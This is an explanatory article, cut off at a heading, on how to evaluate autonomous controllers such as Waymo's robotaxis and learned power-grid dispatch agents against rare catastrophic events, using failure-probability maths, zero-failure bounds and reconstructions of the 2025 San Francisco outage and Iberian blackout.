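# Evaluating autonomous controllers on rare catastrophic events that operating records barely contain

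## Controllers, tail events and what the records leave out

An autonomous controller is software that senses a physical system and acts on it without a person approving each action. Examples include the program that drives a driverless taxi and the program that opens a circuit breaker when a power line carries too much current. Some controllers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, and others learned their behaviour from data or from practice in a simulator. A controller's operating record, the logged history of its real use, is a weak guide to its worst failures, because the events that cause them are so improbable per mile or per hour that the log holds few examples or none. Such events are called tail events because they lie in the tail of a probability distribution.

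Two systems in use in 2026 show the difficulty. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 200 million miles by August, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites the company's safety data as evidence that the cars already make roads safer. In Xinchang County, in eastern China, a grid company lets a learned "dispatch agent" run part of the local network. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, when solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local lines, the agent ended the reverse flow by shutting down hydropower units and adjusting five lines. It also reports that local use of renewable energy has risen by about 32 percent in a year.

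Those are good records, but excess solar power on a hot afternoon recurs every summer. The published account of the pilot includes no storm that cut two lines within a minute. If some mix of road, weather and other drivers that causes Waymo's software to fail occurs once in a billion miles, 200 million miles would most likely not contain it.

### Scenarios and the probability of failure

A scenario, written $x$, is a full specification of what the controller's surroundings do during one test: where the other cars start, how they drive, what errors creep into the sensor readings. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the mathematics. A simulator $f$ turns the scenario into a history of states, $s = f(x)$. A safety property specifies what must never happen in that history, for instance that two cars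 touch. The failure region $F$ is the set of scenarios whose histories break the property. The natural distribution $p(x)$ describes how often each scenario occurs in real use, and the failure probability adds up $p$ over the failure region:

$$P(\text{fail}) = \int_F p(x)\,dx$$

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) gives a small driving example in which a rule-based controller crosses a four-way junction while a second car turns into its lane. The simulator adds random errors to the controller's perception of the other car's position and velocity. There are four errors at each of 24 time steps, so $x$ is a list of 96 numbers. Failure means the cars come closer than a set distance. Six million runs, which took 4.2 days, gave an estimated $P(\text{fail})$ of about 2 in 10,000. A simulated moon lander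 in the same paper failed in about 6 of every 10 million runs, and plain repetition for the lander took two billion runs and 520 days of sampling time.

The failure region depends on the controller, so changing the braking rule moves some scenarios out of the region and others into it. The natural distribution $p$ is supposed to describe the world, and someone has to specify it from expert knowledge or data. This is difficult because the probability of a rare failure depends on $p$ where the data are scarcest.

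### Why replaying the log is not enough

The easiest way to test a new controller is to feed it an old log and see what it would have done. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, in which the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Suppose the log shows a car cutting across three lanes and the older software braking late, but the new software brakes early. In the replay, the car behind follows its recorded path and hits the test car from behind, a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. A replay can also miss dangers that the new controller creates. If the controller hesitates at a junction, it may provoke an impatient driver into overtaking, but replaying the log won't reveal this because the recorded driver was never provoked.

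Closed-loop simulation removes this defect by making the surroundings react to the controller. In a power grid, the reaction is mostly physics. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) describes the loop for a learned controller: it reads the state of the grid and acts, the action combines with any simultaneous disturbance, and the resulting state goes back to the controller. If the controller opens a line, current immediately redistributes over the remaining lines, and the line flows in the old log no longer apply. An evaluator can still reuse inputs that do not depend on the controller, such as weather and most customer demand, and let the simulator compute the rest. For driving, $x$ then holds starting positions and the random draws that govern how other drivers respond, instead of their recorded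 paths.

### How a power grid fails

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When demand exceeds generation, the large spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current, nominally 50 or 60 cycles a second, drops. A surplus of generation makes the frequency rise. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at a given point, is more local, so it can climb dangerously in one region while frequency looks normal everywhere. Lines also heat up as they carry more current, which limits how much they can carry.

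Protection relays guard grid equipment by measuring current, voltage or frequency locally and opening a circuit breaker, often within a fraction of a second, when the reading leaves its allowed range. This protects the line or generator but can harm the rest of the grid. When a line is disconnected, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload and be disconnected by their own relays. A chain of outages in which each disconnection overloads or disturbs what remains is called a cascade. The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 ended in one.

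The main defence is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N components to survive the loss of any one of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues apply the usual check to transmission lines. They remove one line at a time, recalculate the load on every remaining branch and count the branches above their thermal limit. A grid with 10,000 components needs 10,000 such calculations, which a computer can manage. But it has about 50 million possible pairs of losses and about 167 billion triples. A cascade involves several losses, and nobody has checked every combination. Even after a single loss, a grid can pass the thermal check while its voltages and power flows oscillate for too long.

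### Which grid controllers act alone

Grids have long relied on autonomous controllers as defined above. Relays are one kind, and generators carry two more. An automatic voltage regulator holds the voltage at the machine's terminals, and a governor adjusts the turbine as its speed changes. These controllers follow fixed rules and act on local measurements. People still make most decisions about the network as a whole. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that even finding a fault and restoring supply is often still manual work on local distribution networks.

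Learned controllers have barely got past trials. The Xinchang pilot goes furthest among the published cases of 2025 and 2026 because its agent issues commands itself, but it covers only one county. Elsewhere in the same province, a system called the "virtual chief dispatcher" assists a human dispatcher, according to China Daily (2025). The Texas grid operator's white paper, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), likewise describes tools that give operators recommendations. Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, wrote "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*.

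Europe is at a similar stage. AINETUS, an assistant developed with the transmission operators RTE and TenneT, gives operators recommendations. The move from simulation to real operation is one of the uses its developers are still working towards, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. Its learning agents train in the Grid2Op simulator, according to LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts it. The European Commission asks for validation on operational grids in its 2027 call for projects, *Large scale operational validation and upscaling of state-of-the-art (Generative) AI tools*, so most of that work is still to come.

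Research explains some of the caution. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, names brittleness under rare disturbances as one of the obstacles to deployment, and proposes a fixed safety filter that simulates each action before allowing it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their controller against randomly generated swings in demand on a model grid with nine buses, the nodes where lines meet. They had to choose the size of the swings themselves because they had no representative real data. Evaluators of a learned grid controller therefore have almost no operating record to start from, unlike evaluators of a driverless taxi, who have a long record that contains very few catastrophic events.

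### Why records omit the tail

The most obvious reason operating records contain so few catastrophic events is that these events seldom happen. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They explain that most data carry little information about such rare events, and that the amount of data an analyst needs grows steeply as the events get rarer. They estimate that a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have one fatal event about every 100 million miles on average.

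Liu and Feng's formal result is about training, in which a learning algorithm estimates from a batch of examples how to adjust the controller. It assumes that ordinary driving contributes nothing to this estimate on average, and that only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples, the critical ones, carry a signal. Because the ordinary examples still add noise, they prove, the estimate from all the data has a variance at least $1/\rho$ times that of an estimate that counts ordinary examples as zero. If one example in a million is critical, the factor is a million. The proof also assumes that the typical size of an example's contribution is the same whether or not it is critical, which they defend mainly for the start of training, when the network is still close to its random initial settings. Evaluation has the same problem even without this last assumption. In $n$ independent trials with failure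 probability $P$, the relative error of a simple failure count is about $1/\sqrt{nP}$. An estimate accurate to within about 10 percent therefore takes about $100/P$ trials, or ten billion miles for an event that happens once in 100 million miles. This arithmetic still holds, although the paper's remark that no driverless cars of this type were commercially available has become outdated since 2022.

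Records also describe a system that may no longer exist. Grids are losing controllable power stations and gaining wind and solar plants, whose output varies with the weather. Very large computing sites have also connected, and their demand can change fast enough to disturb the grid around them. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, prepared an alert on such sites for publication in May 2026 (board paper: *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry*, 2026), and Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* recommends closer monitoring and possible controls for rapid load changes. Twenty years of grid data contain few hours with such sites connected. In driving, the natural distribution $p$ shifts whenever a fleet enters a new city or starts to use motorways, so the old log remains a fair sample only of the old $p$.

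A log covers only the states that the previous controller or human operators took the system to, so it can miss states that a new controller will produce. A learned grid controller that may switch lines can create network layouts that no dispatcher ever used; 20 switchable lines allow more than a million on-off combinations. Malik lists poor generalisation to unfamiliar layouts among the weaknesses of learned grid control. Similarly, a car that brakes earlier than people do will put the drivers behind it in situations that human driving data hardly contain. More years of logging would help with rare events, but less with a grid that keeps changing, and hardly at all with states that only the new controller produces.

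### Four questions about failure

"Is it safe?" is too vague to test. Corso and colleagues split it into three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Delecki and colleagues work on another task, learning what the failures look like as a group, which formally means sampling from $p$ restricted to the failure region.

A toy problem from their paper shows how different the answers can be. Two independent disturbances, $x_0$ and $x_1$, each follow a standard bell curve. The system fails when $x_0$ is at least 3 or at most −3, and $x_1$ is at least 3. The point (4, 5) is a failure, so failures exist. The corners (3, 3) and (−3, 3) tie as the most likely failures. The failures form two separate clusters close to those corners. Their total probability is 0.0027 × 0.00135, or about 3.6 in a million, which can't be calculated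 from any single failing point. An optimiser that reports only one corner misses the other cluster, which is equally probable. Delecki and colleagues criticise optimisation methods in general because they tend to settle on a single failure.

| Question | In symbols | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Does any failure exist? | some $x \in F$ | adversarial search; generated extreme scenarios |
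| Which failure is likeliest? | the $x \in F$ with the largest $p(x)$ | adversarial search that also scores likelihood |
| What do failures look like? | samples from $p(x \mid x \in F)$ | reconstruction of past disasters, one case at a time; importance sampling and splitting |
| How probable is failure? | $\int_F p(x)\,dx$ | the operating record; extrapolation from near misses; importance sampling; splitting |

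A search can make any simulated car crash if the disturbances are violent enough, so finding a failure means little unless the evaluator also considers how likely it is, or at least requires the other simulated drivers to obey traffic law. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret. Corso and colleagues point out that when the evaluator can only run the controller and watch, proving that no failure exists may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs. Formal verification, which reasons mathematically about a known model of the system, can prove this, but it often fails to scale to large systems.

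## What a failure-free record can prove

A clean operating record puts an upper limit on a controller's plausible failure rate, but it never shows that the controller cannot fail. The limit follows from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet fails at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, and what happens on one mile has no effect on any other. Over $n$ miles the expected number of failures is $rn$, and the probability of exactly $k$ failures is

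$$P(k) = e^{-rn}\,\frac{(rn)^k}{k!}$$

A clean record has $k = 0$, so its probability is $e^{-rn}$. The evaluator raises $r$ until this probability falls to 5 percent, which happens when $e^{-rn} = 0.05$, or $rn = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most $r$ therefore takes about $3.0/r$ failure-free miles. If one failure has occurred, the evaluator adds $P(0)$ and $P(1)$, solves $e^{-rn}(1 + rn) = 0.05$, and gets about $4.74/r$ miles.

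| Failures in the record | Exposure needed | Driving: at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Grid: at most one event per 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00/r$ | 275 million miles | 150 years |
| 1 | $4.74/r$ | 435 million miles | 237 years |
| 2 | $6.30/r$ | 578 million miles | 315 years |
| 3 | $7.75/r$ | 711 million miles | 388 years |

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, took the 2013 US death rate as its human benchmark, the same rate the driving column uses. It reached the same 275 million miles using a per-mile probability of survival. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

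The 95 percent means that a fleet exactly as deadly as the benchmark would have only a 5 percent chance of producing a record this good. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe. A fleet safer than the benchmark can also fail the test. With half the human death rate, it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of none. A Bayesian calculation can turn the record into a probability that the fleet is safe, but the answer depends heavily on how confident the evaluator was beforehand, as *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, points out.

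### How many miles it takes to beat human drivers

The 275 million miles assume a perfect record, and a large fleet will sooner or later be involved in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet must drive if its true death rate $\lambda$ is somewhat below the human rate $\lambda_0$:

$$n = \lambda \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80 percent chance of passing. A fleet 20 percent safer than people would need to drive about 11 billion miles. Removing the 0.842 reduces that to about 5 billion, but leaves the fleet only an even chance of passing. Small improvements are almost impossible to show because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so a 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion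 miles.

People often quote the billions of miles without mentioning that the figure is for showing a 20 percent improvement over human drivers. The formula behind it uses an approximation meant for 30 or more failures, so it does not suit a fleet that is far safer than people. For such a fleet, a test based on exact Poisson probabilities requires fewer miles. After 578 million miles, a fleet passes if it has had two deaths or fewer, and a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than people has an 87 percent chance of passing.

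All these figures depend on knowing the human rate, an assumption Kalra and Paddock call optimistic. Police never hear about many crashes, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If a fleet needs ten years to prove its safety, the human rate it is compared with may be out of date by then.

### Where driving stands in 2026

On its public safety hub, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, still its latest figure in late November. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. The 95 percent reduction is 55 crashes, which means Waymo's cars had about 3 and human drivers would have had about 58. The 95 percent Poisson range for a count of 3 is about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8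 crashes would be an 85 percent reduction, so chance does not explain the difference.

Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its mileage corresponds to 2.96 expected deaths, slightly below the 3.0 needed for a significant result even if no deaths had occurred.

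The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, provided an outside check in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to December 2024, with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, but human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the narrative of each Waymo incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent range of roughly 60 to 75 percent.

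The same study shows that 50 million miles provide little evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in that period, while human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes, about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would bring an average of 1.1 involvements, so a fleet only as safe as the average driver would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

The 2.2 is also twice the national figure of 1.09, partly because it counts vehicles, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. Vehicles are the right unit for comparison with a fleet. Waymo's hub gives the example of two human drivers who each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Measured against 2.2 involvements, a clean record would need only about 136 million miles, so the evaluator's choice of benchmark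 can halve the requirement.

### Objections to the benchmarks

The human average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone, and the headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls that standard too low. Teoh and colleagues grant that a crash rate below the human average does not make a fleet "safe", but they defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive. Waymo adds that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can compute their crash rate. It does cite a stricter comparison, made with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims over about 25 million miles than human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. This answers part of the objection, because newer cars have better safety equipment, but some of their drivers are still drunk or distracted.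 The result also rests on two injury claims, a count that Jang (2026) quotes from the same research in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag opened, which happens whether or not anyone is aboard, are also down 82 percent. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using federal data from several companies. Someone was hurt in 66 percent of the human crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones, and 44 percent of the driverless ones with a passenger aboard. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the apparent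 gap in severity. They don't account for the gap in how often the cars crash, and the airbag figures make it unlikely that they explain most of Waymo's advantage.

Where the miles are driven also matters. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it lacks the mileage data to do the same for time of day. The IIHS study uses whole urban areas, so its San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland. It found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 3 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had only two. The two analyses make different assumptions and both find large reductions, so together they are better evidence than either alone, though both depend on mileage that Waymo supplies.

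None of this justifies inferring death rates from injury rates. Jang found that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes than human drivers, with far fewer single-vehicle crashes and fewer collisions while turning across oncoming traffic, so the ratio of deaths to injuries among human drivers may not apply to driverless cars.

### Twenty quiet years on a grid

A grid's exposure is measured in time, and there is only one of each grid. If a certain kind of blackout comes once in 50 years on average, a 20-year record will contain 0.4 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67 percent, so an engineer should expect two decades without such a blackout even though the danger is real. At 95 percent confidence, a record with no such blackouts shows only that they come no more often than about once in seven years. If the record does contain one, dividing events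 by years gives a rate of once in 20 years, two and a half times too high.

Pooling ten grids over 20 years gives 200 grid-years, more than the 150 failure-free grid-years given in the table, but they may contain far fewer than 200 separate chances to fail. Grids differ in their weather, power stations and rules, and neighbouring grids can fail together, as Spain's and Portugal's did in April 2025. A newly installed controller has an even shorter record. One failure-free year supports only the claim that it causes no more than about three blackouts a year.

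### When many cars fail together

The Poisson calculation treats every mile as a separate trial. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the city's traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person at a remote centre and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step when it had fewer cars, and the step had worked in smaller power cuts.

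In a later filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) said that signals started to fail around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests to the remote staff rose well above their usual volume, the staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes videos of them with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

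Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo cautions that some of these were ordinary traffic delays, and says that more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the rest. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals. It also reports that stationary Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. (It speaks of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing shows that this is the number of stops.)

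Each car behaved cautiously and more or less as designed, but they failed together because they shared a pool of remote staff. Once requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, every new request lengthened the wait for the others. Records of driving on ordinary days, or in small power cuts, show almost nothing about where that threshold lies. A fleet also moves closer to it as it grows, even if the software doesn't change.

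The zero-failure bound can be badly wrong when failures cluster. If the failure rate should produce three failures in 275 million miles, but failures come ten at a time from shared causes, the record should contain only 0.3 clusters. The chance that it is clean then rises from 5 percent to $e^{-0.3}$, or 74 percent, and restoring the original confidence would take ten times the distance. For a failure like the one in San Francisco, exposure should be measured by how many large power cuts a large fleet has been through, rather than by miles. In December 2025 that number was tiny.

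Crash statistics also miss most of the harm. Waymo's hub includes any collision in which someone runs into a stationary Waymo car, but it doesn't count an ambulance stuck behind one, because there was no crash. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and its staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests. Both changes address request surges, but neither shows how the fleet would behave if, say, the mobile network failed.

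### New software and new cities

The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they usually share its faults. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road-safety regulator, concerns an investigation into how Waymo's software behaves around stopped school buses. Even with a shared fault, the Poisson calculation holds as long as the cars run into the triggering situation independently, but it fails if thousands of cars meet that situation in the same week, for instance when schools reopen or the company installs a new release.

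Each new release of driving software can change the driver's risk overnight, Jang writes in the paper on pricing, whereas insurers normally assume that risk changes slowly. If the 271.3 million miles were spread evenly over ten releases, the newest would have about 27 million. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the newest release's death rate is below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Waymo pools its releases, arguing fairly that splitting the miles weakens the statistics and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of automatic emergency braking. The pooled record shows how the fleet has performed so far, but it cannot show that the newest release is as good as its predecessors. For that, Waymo relies on tests before release.

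When a company fixes the fault behind a fatal crash, an evaluator can count both the crash and the miles driven by the old software, or exclude both. If the fix makes the crash irrelevant, as the company may argue, it makes those miles irrelevant too. A bound calculated from the miles without the death is meaningless.

The record is also evidence only about the natural distribution $p$ that produced it. More than 90 percent of the mileage that Jang analysed came from three urban areas. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways, and it includes little or no snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other companies or in places where Waymo does not yet operate.

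### The older limit on testing software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. A common target in civil aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously and 340 years for a thousand. In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued that it was infeasible to quantify the reliability of life-critical real-time software to such levels.

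Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. They looked at models that extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix faults, at calculations that combine the reliabilities of redundant parts, and at the argument that good engineering practice yields good software. Each becomes inadequate as the target gets stricter. Combining them lets an evaluator defend a higher level of reliability, but they concluded that the increase is too small. Their retrospective 20 years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described the same limits. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, starts from the premise that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not tightly enough for avionics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*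 recounts that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Driving is an easier case than those in these papers. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, a target some 270 times looser than the one for aircraft, and a robotaxi company can run thousands of identical cars at once. That is why Waymo's mileage is now close to the zero-failure line for deaths, which looked out of reach in 2016. A target of one blackout in 50 years is looser still, at one in about 440,000 hours, but the operator has only one grid to observe and so gains only one year of data per year.

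## Reconstructing past blackouts and crashes

A single blackout or fatal crash is almost useless for estimating how often such events happen, but it can show how they happen in detail that no amount of data from normal operation provides. Investigators reconstruct the event by building a timeline of the failure from recorded data and checking it against a model of the physics. An evaluator can then put a different controller into the same conditions and see whether it fails too.

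### From scattered logs to a working model

Reconstructing a blackout takes seven steps, though investigators often return to an earlier one when new data arrive.

1. Collect the logs. The operator of the high-voltage grid, the local distribution companies and the owners of power stations each hold part of the record.
2. Align the clocks. Trips (automatic disconnections) can follow each other within milliseconds, so two recorders whose clocks differ by a tenth of a second can reverse cause and effect.
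3. Rebuild the state before the event: which lines and generators were in service, how much power they carried, and what settings their controllers had.
4. Put the trips in order, with the reason for each one where a recorder kept it.
5. Replay the event in a dynamic model, which calculates voltages, generator speeds and controller actions from one fraction of a second to the next.
6. Adjust the model until its curves match the recorded ones.
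7. Change one factor at a time, such as a relay setting or the number of generators running, and rerun the model to see whether the blackout still happens.

The first six steps infer a scenario $x$ from a log $y$. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ measures how well the simulated history agrees with the log, and $p(x)$ is the natural distribution. If the log has gaps, many scenarios $x$ may fit it about equally well. Official investigations usually publish only one account, which amounts to keeping the best-fitting $x$ and dropping the rest.

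### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids cut power to more than 50 million people. According to Digital Substation, a trade site, the grid had passed every N-1 calculation that morning.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, appointed an expert panel to investigate the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, with two chairs from unaffected operators. The panel's factual report of October 2025 gave the sequence of events, and its final report of March 2026 gave causes and recommendations (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). The panel analysed over 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Several Spanish distribution and generating companies were slow to provide usable records. Some records were still missing after the factual report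 came out, according to Gouverneur's workshop presentation *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

The blackout was about voltage, which depends mainly on reactive power. This is the part of the power flow that surges back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down, and equipment that produces it pushes the voltage up. A high-voltage line does both at once, so its net production is roughly

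$$Q_{\text{line}} \approx B V^2 - X I^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ is the current, and $B$ and $X$ are constants of the line. A heavily loaded line absorbs more than it produces, and a lightly loaded one produces more than it absorbs. As Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains, voltages therefore rise when lines carry little current.

Spanish rules at the time made wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, $Q = \kappa P$, regardless of the voltage. Conventional power stations were responsible for adjusting reactive power in response to the voltage. Bialek notes that only ten were doing so that day, with few in the south, where solar output was highest.

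At 12:03 the Iberian grid began to oscillate at 0.63 swings a second, and continued for about five minutes. Bialek attributes this to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. Between 12:19 and 12:22, Iberia swung against eastern Europe about once every five seconds, a long-known tendency of the continental grid. Spanish and French operators followed their shared protocol by cutting exports to France, changing the control mode of the direct-current link between the two countries, and putting idle lines back into service. Bialek counts ten lines, while *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts eleven. Because the voltage dipped during the swings, the operators also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power.

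The oscillations died down, but nearly all of these actions also raised the voltage. Lower exports reduced the power flowing through the grid, and that power was now spread over more lines. By the equation above, the lines then produced more reactive power.

The table shows what happened next. The timings and causes come from *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, Modern Power Systems' account of the factual report. The sizes of the Granada, Badajoz and five-province losses come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides.

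| Time | Event | Cause, as known in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants lose 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by 317 MW | Unknown |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with 355 MW of generation behind it | Overvoltage relay |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW | Unknown |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW | Overvoltage for some, unknown for most |
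| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding begins | Loss of generation |
| 12:33:20–12:33:22 | Alternating-current links to Morocco and France trip | Low frequency; loss of synchronism |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the grid collapses | |

Large renewable plants also cut their output by about 500 MW in the first 48 seconds, without tripping. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a power factor of 0.98, where $\kappa$ is about 0.2, this cut removed about 100 megavars of reactive absorption (the megavar is the unit of reactive power). The Granada transformer was absorbing 165 megavars when it tripped, so losing it raised the voltage more than the whole 500 MW cut had. Each later trip removed more absorption, and the rising voltage set off more relays.

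The automatic defences then made the problem worse. Load-shedding relays respond to falling frequency by disconnecting customers, which is the right response when generation is short. But those customers had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried even less current, so the voltage rose again. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found the schemes had worked as designed. An evaluator who tested them only against generation shortages would have passed them.

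### Relay settings and missing evidence

When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit of 420 kV. The relay that tripped it measured the 220 kV side, so a controller or operator watching only the 400 kV side would have had no warning.

Spain's grid had little margin against overvoltage. Power Magazine explains that Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the gap was 5 kV at most. The panel also found overvoltage relays with thresholds below the required ones, and some that tripped instantly, without a delay to let brief spikes pass. Shunt reactors could have absorbed the excess reactive power, but Spanish operators switch them by hand. ENTSO-E's briefing puts the share in service at 12:32 at about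 58 percent, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

The official incident scale barely registers the overvoltage and oscillations in the Spanish blackout. It counts an overvoltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, and Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above nominal for only 16. The oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. A blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), reproduces the section of the final report that gives these details. The largest overvoltage blackout in European history is therefore filed under loss of generation, loss of load and blackout, with no voltage violation for Spain, so a search of incident databases for Spanish voltage violations would miss it.

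Whether a plant in the Badajoz trips disconnected because of the overvoltage or helped to cause it depends on a difference of a few kilovolts and a few hundredths of a second. A phasor measurement unit, which takes time-stamped readings many times a second, recorded 435.4 kV at the moment one of the lines there tripped. If the voltage passed 435 kV before the trip, the plant may have been entitled to disconnect. But the unit calculates each value over a short window of time, so the figure may include the jump that the trip itself caused. The slower control-room readings that Gouverneur shows for the area range from 429.9 to 434.0 kV.

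Investigators can partly check for trips missing from the records by using grid frequency, which falls in proportion to the generation lost. For the trips of 12:33:17 and 12:33:18, the recorded losses total about 930 MW, but the fall in frequency implies more than 1,100 MW. Some plants evidently disconnected without leaving a record that the investigators could obtain.

The final report did not close all these gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not find the cause of some trips because the owners had no fault recordings. The panel also warned that its sequence of events may omit some trips, and that imprecise clocks make the exact order hard to establish. It did make progress on the unexplained 317 MW rise, which could have been real demand or rooftop solar panels switching off and leaving their owners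 to draw from the grid. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed rooftop systems tripping as the transmission voltage rose, which supports the solar explanation for at least part of the 317 MW.

### What the simulations showed

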